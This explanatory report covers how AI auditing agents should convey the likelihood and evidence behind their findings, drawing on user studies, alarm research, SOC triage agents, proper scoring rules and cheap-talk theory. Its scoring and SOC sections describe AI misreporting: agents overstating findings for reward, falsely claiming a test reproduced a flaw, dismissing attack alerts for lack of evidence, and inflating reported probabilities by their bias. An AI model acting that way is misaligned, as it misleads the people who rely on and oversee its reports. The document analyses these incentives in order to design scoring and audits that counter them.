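US Army researchers who studied the code in the 1960s and 1970s found that users did not fully separate the two grades. They tended to assign matching pairs, such as B with 2, and when officers judged whether a report was true, the number influenced them more than the letter. Matching pairs can be correct, because reliable sources do tend to supply true information. But if an agent's two grades match in every report, one of them is redundant.

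The number scale also mixes evidence categories with terms that sound like probabilities. Grade 1 is an evidence category because it requires confirmation by other independent sources. Grade 2 sounds like a probability, but it is also defined by evidence, as information that is unconfirmed, logical, and consistent with what else is known. That definition doesn't ensure that most grade 2 reports are true. Kent complained that "possibly true" sat in the middle of the scale, as if it meant middling odds.

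Kent found similar confusion among the analysts who interpreted aerial photographs. They called a building's function "possible" if it was more likely than any other they had considered, which was close to what he meant by "probable". Labels such as "unconfirmed, consistent with other information" and "contradicted by other information" would avoid the problem.

### Rules for drafting

An agent's instructions can turn these lessons into a few rules:

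1. Use one fixed list of terms. If the agent produces a number, a program should choose the term, with a stated rule for boundaries, such as counting 80% as "very likely".
2. Print both ends of the range beside the term every time. A key at the end of the report is not enough.
3. Use one likelihood term per claim, without adding "appears", "we believe" or "may".
4. Do not use "possible" as a degree of likelihood. If the agent can't estimate the odds, it should say so and explain what is missing.
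5. Keep likelihood words out of evidence categories. "Probably confirmed" does not tell the maintainer whether a test ran.
6. Describe the evidence in its own sentence.

Under these rules, the agent that found the upload flaw would write: "It is very likely (80–95%) that an ordinary user can write a file outside the upload directory. The agent traced the file name from the archive to the write call but has not run an exploit."

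## How readers act on numbers, words and labels

A maintainer can understand "very likely (80–95%)" exactly as the agent meant it and still handle the finding badly. Experiments can measure what readers believe about a claim, whether they verify it, and whether they make better decisions. These outcomes can change separately. For example, a display that raises trust in true and false findings alike may lead readers to check less and accept more errors. Most studies measure only belief, usually by asking people how much they trust a message.

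### What readers believe

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran a large experiment on belief with 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. One group saw the answer alone. Each of the other groups also saw one of these displays:

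- a label reading "high" or "low" confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

People rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated their trust again. In the first rating, people who saw plain labels reported slightly more trust than people who saw percentages, by 0.13 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a random person who saw a label would report more trust than a random person who saw a percentage about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Source icons also led to slightly more trust than percentages, but no display differed detectably from showing nothing. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the effect of the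 format disappeared, and they trusted correct answers more than wrong ones by 1.9 standard deviations.

The stated level of confidence also made little difference. Across all the displays that included one, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. If maintainers reacted the same way, they would believe a finding reported at 30% almost as readily as one reported at 85%. But each participant saw only one answer and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the display.

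The small advantage of labels is not a reason to prefer them, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct. Trusting the display more therefore could not have helped anyone spot an error.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29, most of whom preferred percentages to labels. The interviewees disagreed about what the percentage measured. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and saw no need to check again. Eight interviews can't show how common this mistake is, but it would be serious in an audit. A verdict such as "traced, not reproduced" makes it less likely because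 readers can see which check is missing.

### What words and numbers seem to recommend

Readers can also take a forecast as advice even when it doesn't recommend anything. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. In the larger of two experiments (601 people), the adviser said that the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 25% or 75% chance of doing so. People then rated how clearly the adviser had communicated the probability and how clearly the adviser had recommended for or against investing.

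The adviser had made no recommendation, but people who read words still rated the recommendation as clearer than the probability. People who read numbers rated the probability as clearer. Both differences were larger for the low forecasts, and the difference for "likely" could have been due to chance.

This fits Kent's concern that a word such as "improbable" sounds more negative than the writer means. Collins and Mandel suggest separating forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice. An agent could write, "There is a 25% chance that an attacker can exploit this. I recommend spending an hour testing it, because a successful attack would expose customer records."

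The implied advice also affected the adviser's reputation. After a low forecast, people found an adviser who had said "25%" more credible than one who had said "unlikely" if the stock rose, and less credible if it fell. For high forecasts, the format made no difference. People seemed to judge the adviser mainly by whether the advice they had inferred turned out well. Scoring an agent's record is therefore a better way to assess it than relying on maintainers' opinions after one memorable success or failure.

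### Whether readers verify

In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that about 95% reported verifying some answers, though not all. They most often looked for more information online, read the AI's sources or checked what other people had said. Asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. These are self-reports, so they may overstate how much people check.

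In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) instead recorded what people did. They asked 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Each person saw an AI's answer to every question, and half of those answers were wrong. People could open the links in the answer or search the web before responding.

The researchers compared four versions of the AI's answers. One showed no uncertainty, and another showed a single score for the whole answer. A third showed the answer as a diagram of a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score on each part. The fourth shaded each word by the probability the model had assigned to its tokens, the pieces of text a model produces one at a time.

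| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 4.09 | 62% |
| Each argument | 67% | 3.96 | 65% |
| Each word | 73% | 4.16 | 65% |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, by about as much when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%) as when it was right (from 83% to 89%).

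The diagram mainly led people to check less. People who saw it clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less sure of their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram instead of checking outside sources.

No display significantly changed the share of correct answers, so the drop in checking did no measurable harm, perhaps because these participants gained little from checking. One person reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. A maintainer who can run a decisive test would lose more by skipping it. The displays also differed in layout and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences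 in results.

Agents' reports often set out an argument step by step. The result for the diagram suggests that readers can mistake a tidy chain of reasoning, with a number on every step, for finished verification. The report should therefore mark which steps the agent tested and which it only inferred.

### Whether numbers make people act

Critics of numerical probabilities, such as Lowenthal, worry that a precise figure makes a judgment look more rigorous than it is. If they are right, decision-makers who see numbers should be more willing to act and less willing to wait for more information. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this prediction on officials in two advanced US military education programmes and on people recruited online.

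The participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or support for local forces fighting an insurgency. The researchers randomly gave them the probabilities in words or in numbers, then asked them to rate their support for the action and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

| Group | People | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
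|---|---|---|
| Officials, main group | 208 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Officials, second group | 199 | −0.81 |
| Online participants | 1,458 | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make any group more willing to act, and they clearly made two of the three groups more cautious. They also increased support for waiting, which rose from 3.1 to 4.1 in the second group of officials, who read only about the rescue. Readers' confidence in their own decisions barely changed.

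Friedman and colleagues could not explain the extra caution, but it may have arisen because numbers are easier to combine. In the second group's version of the rescue, the hostages were "likely" (65%) to be in the building, and if they were, soldiers were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. Multiplying the two gives a 52% chance of success, which is less reassuring than either phrase. The experiment can't show whether the caution improved decisions, because the scenarios had no right answer.

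The same study did find overconfidence in people who had to produce probabilities. Officials and online participants answered 35 questions about world affairs in words or in numbers. After the researchers converted the answers to a common scale, the officials who used numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and they gave extreme answers more often. Other conversion methods reduced the gap to 6–11%, and the gap was not significant among the more accurate half of participants. This result is another reason to have an agent assess the same findings once in words and once in numbers, but it is not evidence that numbers mislead readers.

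### When readers understand the word correctly

A lottery experiment found that numbers could also make people value a gamble more highly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 British adults lottery tickets that might pay £2. They told 51 of them the chance of winning as a number and the other 149 as a phrase from the UN climate panel's reports, such as "likely" for 75%. Everyone named the lowest price they would accept for each ticket. The computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher, so people had a reason to state what the ticket was really worth to them.

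Afterwards, the people who had read phrases wrote down the probability they thought each one meant. Those who had translated a phrase roughly as intended still set lower prices than the number group, by about 14p at 50% and 23p at 75%. At 1%, 25% and 99%, the differences could have been due to chance.

The researchers attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Someone may guess correctly that "likely" means 75% but still price the ticket lower because the word is vague. If so, teaching readers an official list of words would not make them treat words and numbers alike. The evidence is limited, though, because the group given numbers was small and people translated the words into numbers only after setting their prices.

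The lower prices people asked for after seeing the phrase were sometimes more accurate. A ticket with a 50% chance is worth 100p on average. People who saw the phrase asked for an average of 109p, and people who saw the number asked for 120p. At 75%, where the ticket is worth 150p, the averages were 140p and 154p, so the number led to a more accurate price. Both groups asked for about 75p for a ticket with a 1% chance, which is worth 2p, so many people were probably not calculating expected values.

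Numbers reduced enthusiasm for a military raid and increased it for a lottery ticket, so a designer can't rely on them to make readers either more cautious or bolder. The raid involved several probabilities, including the chance of deaths, while each ticket involved a single chance of a prize.

### Messages that changed what people accepted

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a task with right and wrong answers. In recorded puzzle sessions, a person who could see the target pattern told an AI which piece to place and where. The AI could see the pieces but not the target, and chose the right piece only about 36% of the time. The researchers asked 210 British adults to take the instructor's place, read the AI's messages and say whether they would accept each move.

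Five groups saw the same moves, each with different information. The table shows how often each group would have accepted right and wrong moves, and the gap between the two rates.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
| Message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
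| Description, plus hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often repeated the instruction in vague terms, which gave them nothing to check. An exact description, with no statement of probability, let them compare the piece the AI had placed with the piece they had asked for, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves. They rated the AI's confidence at about 86 out of 100 in both cases.

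Hedges helped further when the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put them. No agent can do this, so 37 points is what very well-placed warnings could achieve, and a real system shouldn't be expected to match it. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own stated uncertainty, the gap was smaller than with the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

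These hedges failed because the model's uncertainty was uninformative, with an AUROC of only 0.5 on the moves in this study. About 69% of the moves the model flagged were wrong, but so were about 64% of all moves. When the model hedged a correct move, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. An agent that adds "this may be wrong" to its findings should therefore pass the same test as an agent that reports probabilities.

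Poelitz and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and their choices didn't affect the rest of the puzzle. The study still comes closer to measuring whether people make better decisions than studies that measure only self-reported trust, because it separately counts how often people accepted right moves and wrong moves.

### What a designer can take from these studies

No format does best on every outcome. Interviewees liked percentages, but people trusted them slightly less than labels. Shading words increased agreement without improving accuracy, and the diagram led people to check less but did not change agreement. Trust and popularity are therefore poor targets for a designer. The strongest case is for telling readers exactly what the agent did, because that gave people a way to catch errors themselves.

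Showing readers a good probability may not be enough to improve their decisions. Poelitz and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy in which people followed an AI's high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure. A low probability helps most when the reader can do something the agent could not, such as log in to the live server.

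Warnings can also lead readers to reject good advice. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's answers reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

Most participants in these studies were laypeople who judged a handful of cases, and even the national security officials read invented scenarios. Maintainers may react differently because they know their code, can run tests and learn an agent's tendencies over hundreds of findings. Operators who handle alarms all day are a separate case. A team choosing between two formats should try both on its own readers.

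### A small test for a team's own readers

1. Choose 40 resolved findings that the readers have not seen, 20 real and 20 false. Include some that the agent rated low.
2. Write each finding in both formats, for example with a percentage at the top or with a verdict. Keep the evidence underneath identical, so that the test compares formats and not amounts of information.
3. Give each reader 20 findings in one format and the other 20 in the other, with ten real findings in each set. Swap the formats for half of the readers. Nobody should see the same finding twice.
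4. Ask readers whether they would accept each finding and spend time on it, or reject it. Record whether they opened the cited code first, and ask how likely they think the finding is to be real.
5. For each format, calculate the share of real findings that readers accepted and the share of false findings that they rejected.

The answers in the fourth step record belief, verification and decisions separately. If a format raises readers' estimates equally for real and false findings, it increases their trust without helping them tell the two apart.

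The team should then convert the acceptance rates into hours. The invented results below come from applying each format's rates to the earlier example of 200 candidate flaws, 40 of them real, and counting ten hours lost for every real flaw that a reader rejects.

| | Percentage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings accepted | 95% | 75% |
| False findings rejected | 40% | 75% |
| Hours lost if a check takes one hour | 154 | 170 |
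| Hours lost if a check takes three hours | 422 | 310 |

Readers separate real findings from false ones better with the verdict than with the percentage. With the verdict, they accept real findings 50 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 35 points with the percentage. But when checks are quick, readers lose fewer hours with the percentage, because missing a real flaw then loses them much more time than investigating a false one. When a check takes three hours, the verdict is clearly better.

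With eight readers, each format gets 80 judgments of real findings and 80 of false ones. The 15-point difference between 50 and 35 points then has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could be due to chance. The margin may be wider because judgments by the same reader are not independent. A small team can narrow it by repeating the test with new findings.

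## How operators act on two-level and graded alarms

An operator has to respond to reports as they arrive, often in the middle of other work and with only a few seconds for each, while a maintainer can usually leave a finding for a few hours. Alarms are the closest case with decades of research. In alarm experiments, a machine sends a busy person hundreds of verdicts, and the experimenter knows which ones were right.

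Most alarms have two levels, such as a green light and a red one. A graded alarm adds levels in between, such as a yellow light for "possibly faulty". Each level stands for a range of probabilities, so the experiments on graded alarms apply less directly to evidence categories such as "traced, not reproduced".

### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

An alarm for a rare fault is usually wrong, like a positive test for a rare disease. Suppose 1 case in 100 is a fault, and an alarm catches 95% of faults but also sounds on 5% of normal cases. Among 10,000 cases, it sounds for 95 faults and 495 normal cases, so 16% of its 590 alarms are right.

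Catching every fault would raise the share of correct alarms only to 17%. For half of its alarms to be correct, the system would have to sound on just under 1% of normal cases instead of 5%. When it stays silent, there is already no fault in 9,405 of 9,410 cases. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold can produce mostly false alarms. Many designers instead choose a low threshold to avoid missing any faults, which adds false alarms.

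### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means getting on with other work while it is silent. False alarms give operators a reason to comply less, and missed faults give them a reason to rely less.

In practice, false alarms can damage both compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded on 32 of 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but caught only 8 of the 40 faults.

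Students whose alarm missed faults acted every time it sounded, but they tracked the target worse because they kept checking the gauge. Students whose alarm sounded falsely ignored some true alarms and were worse at telling faults from normal readings. They also tracked badly while the alarm was silent, even though it never missed a fault.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no clear sign of this spillover in four experiments with 256 people, though they had not designed the experiments to detect it. If it does occur with agents, many false findings would lead maintainers to waste time both checking those findings and rereading code in which the agent had correctly found nothing.

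### Answering as often as the alarm is right

Many people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are right, a habit called probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which about 90% of participants did this and about 10% answered either all alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy if the operator can't tell one alarm from another. Suppose 30% of alarms are right and the operator answers a random 30% of them. The operator then makes the right choice in

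$$0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 58\%$$

of cases, while ignoring every alarm would be right in 70%. Ignoring them all may still be a bad idea, because a missed fault can do far more harm than a needless response. But if the costs are the same for every alarm, either all of them are worth answering or none are. Answering only some makes sense when the costs change, for example because the operator is busier at some moments than at others.

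In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They solved subtraction problems to order supplies while an alarm system checked about six containers of product a minute. They had five seconds to decide whether to rework each container. The alarm was right 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and the researchers told the students how reliable it was. Students lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake.

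When the alarm was right 70% of the time or more, nearly everyone answered nearly every alarm. In the three less reliable groups, the average response rates looked as if students were matching their responses to the alarm's reliability, but individual students used different strategies. Of those 35 students, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, three answered almost all of them, and 16 answered some and ignored others. A team that monitors only the average response rate could therefore miss large differences between analysts, such as one who checks every alarm and another who checks none.

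### What extra levels add

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed graded alarms to get round this problem. The operators in their experiment did a tracking task while judging a display of four numbers, and an alarm showed how likely the numbers were to contain a signal. The researchers concluded that graded alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to the load. The experiment had only four participants, and the benefit appeared only under high workload.

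Later experiments in Berlin used the chemical plant with larger groups. In one, students answered about 70% of the alarms from a two-level system. With three levels, they answered 99% of the red alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and 31% of the yellow warnings, which were right 29% of the time. They also made fewer wrong decisions with three levels and completed more of their ordering work.

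Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then added a fourth level. They gave 44 students a two-, three- or four-level alarm for 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The students could not inspect the containers themselves. All three systems flagged the same 68 containers. The four-level system split them into 16 red alarms, 18 amber warnings that were right half the time, and 34 yellow warnings that were right 18% of the time.

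Students made fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly, and this time the extra levels did not improve the ordering work. With four levels, students answered all 16 red alarms and 12 of the 18 amber warnings, but only one of the 34 yellow warnings.

They had in effect turned four levels back into two, divided between yellow and amber. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that a two-level alarm with that threshold would work as well as four levels. In a follow-up with 60 students at the same laboratory, it worked better. The students who used it answered every alarm, missed fewer faults than any other group and were best at telling faulty containers from good ones. This time, the three-level system's advantage over the ordinary two-level alarm was not significant.

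The table shows the mistakes that these response rates imply for 100 containers, assuming students couldn't tell true from false alerts within a level. In the last column, a missed fault counts ten times as much as a needless repair. Totals use unrounded figures.

| Alarm and response | Missed faults | Needless repairs | All mistakes | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, low threshold, as used | 14 | 22 | 36 | 160 |
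| Three levels, as used | 13 | 11 | 23 | 136 |
| Four levels, as used | 10 | 9 | 19 | 107 |
| Two levels, higher threshold, as used | 7 | 11 | 18 | 81 |
| Two levels, low threshold, every alarm answered | 1 | 39 | 40 | 49 |

The alarm with the higher threshold misses seven faults, but its users make up for this by answering it every time. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this alarm does about as well as the four-level one. When misses are ten times as bad, the best policy is to answer every alarm from the low-threshold system, because even a yellow warning is then worth acting on. Students might have answered more of these alarms if the experiment had penalized misses that heavily. Designers who need operators to do this can instruct them to respond to every alarm, as airlines do with collision warnings.

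### Putting the evidence one step away

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 80 students could open an image that always showed whether a container was faulty. Doing so took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other work.

Students stopped ignoring alarms. Even in the group whose alarms were right only 10% of the time, students checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90%. That group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group whose alarms were right 70% of the time, where more students acted without checking. But checking took time, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

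Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds reduced checking only slightly, but adding a third task reduced it more. With the third task, three of the 12 students whose alarm was right 10% of the time ignored more than 90% of alarms, and those whose alarm was right 70% of the time mostly acted without checking. Access to the evidence therefore helps prevent ignored alarms only if operators have time to check it.

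Extra levels can help operators decide which alarms to check. In the Berlin experiment that compared two levels with three, some students could check the containers. Among them, those with two levels checked 92% of alarms, while those with three checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red alarms. Both groups made equally few mistakes on the containers, and the students with three levels got more of their other work done.

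### Security analysts and AI triage

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organization's computers for attacks. Its analysts can suffer from alert fatigue, in which too many alerts, many of them false, make their attention and decisions less reliable. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed break-ins.

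An AI agent can reduce the number of alerts analysts have to review by closing some itself, but analysts may never see the ones it closes, so they have to trust that it closed them correctly. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack on a simulated company, 225 of them related to the attack. Each agent had to search the logs for evidence and then dismiss the alert or pass it to an analyst. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, treating a failure to find evidence as a finding that there was no attack.

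Asking an agent to review its own decisions made them less accurate. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but overturned 79 right ones. The researchers then built a system in which one agent commits to a decision, a second challenges it in a separate context, and a third judges between them. The system requires stricter evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

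About 95% of the alerts the system passed to analysts were real, but that figure depends on 18% of the test alerts coming from the attack. If only one in 1,000 did, and the system's error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the alerts passed on would be real. The test was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms.

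Models do much better when someone else has already gathered the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which pairs each alert with a selected recording of network traffic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified 96 of 100 alerts correctly. An agent's score on prepared evidence is therefore a poor guide to how far analysts can trust it when it dismisses an alert.

Few studies measure how analysts respond to an AI's verdicts or scores. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, call such evidence scant, and their own study uses simulated analysts. In one condition, the simulated analyst sees uncorrected confidence scores and escalates only alerts that score above 70%. Misses rise, but a higher threshold would produce more misses under any display.

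A more practical problem is that their proposed display singles out the wrong alerts for caution. Its threshold is based on a miss being ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it recommends escalating any alert above 9%. It also marks alerts between 45% and 55% as highly uncertain and escalates them as a precaution, although the 9% rule already covers them. Alerts near 9% are the ones that need a second look, because a little more evidence could change the decision.

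Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts that came with an AI's recommendation, four under each of four displays.

| Display | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
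| What would change the verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar, reason one click away | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Putting the reason one click behind the bar raised accuracy by 17 points and added less than a second per alert, though people found it more tiring. The study doesn't report how often the AI was right, so we can't tell whether people corrected its mistakes or accepted more of its good advice. It was also small, and participants had no other work waiting. Still, like the Berlin experiments, it suggests that easy access to evidence helps. Research in working security centres also supports giving analysts more than a score. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites several studies in which an explicit structure for investigations made analysts more consistent.

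### How many levels to give an operator

Like any other reader, an operator needs only as many alarm levels as there are actions to choose between. Two levels are enough for an operator who can only act or carry on. A third is useful if the operator also has time to check the evidence. Red then means "act now", yellow means "check first" and no alarm means "carry on". The experiments give little reason to add a fourth level unless it leads to a different action.

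Whether the yellow level works depends mainly on how long a check takes. In the example at the start of this section, 95 of the 590 alarms pointed to faults. An operator could check all 590 in about 80 minutes if each took eight seconds, but would need 98 hours if each took ten minutes, and would start to guess or ignore alarms. An auditing agent can shorten the check by linking each alarm to the line of code, the log entry or a test that the operator can run with one click.

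A team should also record how often each operator responds to each alarm level. If operators treat a yellow warning the same as no alarm, as the students with four levels did, the warning has no effect. The team can then send yellow warnings to someone with time to investigate, or raise the alarm threshold and count the faults below it as misses.

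## Scoring and auditing reports so that overstatement does not pay

A red alarm or a "confirmed" finding stays meaningful only if the agent gains nothing by overusing it. Developers train agents to earn high scores, and customers compare agents by their scores, so a badly designed score can lead agents to overstate their findings even if nobody intends it.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest number

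The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating what it believes. It is also strictly proper, in the terms of *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), because no other statement does equally well. Suppose an agent believes that the upload flaw is 70% likely to be real, and it reports q. By the earlier formula for rounding a forecast, its expected penalty is

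$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = 0.21 + (0.7-q)^2.$$

| Reported probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster whose score is the probability she gave to the weather that occurred. If she believes that sun is 70% likely, cloud 20% and rain 10%, reporting those probabilities gives her an average score of 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, but announcing sun with certainty raises it to 0.70.

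Even the Brier score only weakly discourages small exaggerations. If an agent believes a finding is 70% likely to be true, reporting 80% adds just 0.01 to its expected penalty, so any larger bonus for findings rated at least 80% would reward the exaggeration. An agent that chooses its own findings can also lower its average penalty by adding easy ones. If its average over 100 findings is 0.20, adding 100 absurd suspicions rated 0% cuts the average to 0.10. Teams should therefore compare agents on the same list of candidates.

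### What a false confirmation has to cost

If a developer gives an agent one point for every "confirmed" finding and none for any other verdict, the agent scores highest by confirming everything. Awarding the point only when the finding turns out to be real doesn't help, because confirming a finding that has a 20% chance of being real still earns 0.2 points on average, and the agent loses nothing when it is wrong.

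Now let a false confirmation cost k points. Promoting a finding with probability p pays when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

A penalty of one point puts the break-even probability at 50%. To put it at 90%, the penalty has to be nine points.

This assumes that someone checks every confirmation. If the agent keeps its point unless a reviewer objects, and reviewers check only one confirmation in ten, they have to deduct 100 points for each false one they catch. Scoring only the findings that reviewers check is simpler. Awarding one point for a true confirmation and deducting nine for a false one then works at any sampling rate, provided the agent can't predict which findings reviewers will check.

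The penalty makes the agent careful about the probability it reports, but doesn't make it run a test. An agent that is 95% sure of a finding from reading the code would still gain by writing "confirmed: reproduced by a test". A program should therefore assign the verdict from the recorded evidence, while the scoring rule applies to the probability.

### What readers can believe when they cannot check

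If no one checks a report, exaggeration limits how much it can convey. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. It showed that when the two want different actions, the sender in equilibrium reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In their standard example, the truth x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to act on x, and the sender wants the receiver to act on x + b, where b is the sender's bias. Each one's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and the action they wanted. With a bias of 0.05, an agent that estimates a probability of 70% wants the maintainer to act as if it were 75%.

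Exact percentages can't survive this. If the maintainer takes them at face value, the agent will say 75%. If the maintainer learns to subtract five points, the agent will say 80%. Coarse labels can survive, because moving up a whole label would push the maintainer too far. For N labels, the cuts given in *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) are

$$\frac{i}{N} + 2bi(i-N), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, N-1.$$

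With three labels and b = 0.05, they fall at 1/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.13 and 2/3 − 0.2 ≈ 0.47.

| Label | Agent's probability | Maintainer acts as if it were |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–13% | 7% |
| Medium | 13–47% | 30% |
| High | 47–100% | 73% |

An agent whose estimate is exactly at the first cut, 13.3%, would like the maintainer to act on 18.3%. The maintainer would act on 6.7% after one label and 30% after the other, and 18.3% is halfway between them, so neither label is better for the agent. Below the cut, "low" is both accurate and better for the agent. Four labels are impossible because the formula would put the first cut at −5%.

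The top label covers the widest range of probabilities, so a finding at 50% gets the same label as one at 99%. Replacing each probability with the figure in the last column adds 0.016 to the average Brier score, while three equal bins would add 0.009. Greater bias leaves fewer labels. Under the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025), a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only one, so the maintainer learns nothing from the label.

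The result depends on messages that take no effort to send and can't be verified. A working exploit takes effort to produce, and the maintainer can verify it by running it. An agent usually can't produce one for a flaw that doesn't exist. Missing evidence can also be informative. If the maintainer knows that the agent could easily have run a test, a report that omits the result suggests that the test failed. The maintainer can't draw that conclusion if the agent may have lacked the tools, so an agent that reports "could not check" should state the reason.

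Penalties for misreporting can also help, but only if they are large enough. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a penalty for falsifying messages to the original cheap-talk model and finds that, as the penalty shrinks, the new model approaches the original.

### Whether the model fits a trained agent

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender, with biases up to 0.12. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, rather than retreating to coarse labels as Crawford and Sobel's sender does. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

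A reader who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. The simulated reader in this study did that, because the researchers fitted it to each model's own messages. Vagueness would not have helped the models, so the study can't show what they would do when it does help.

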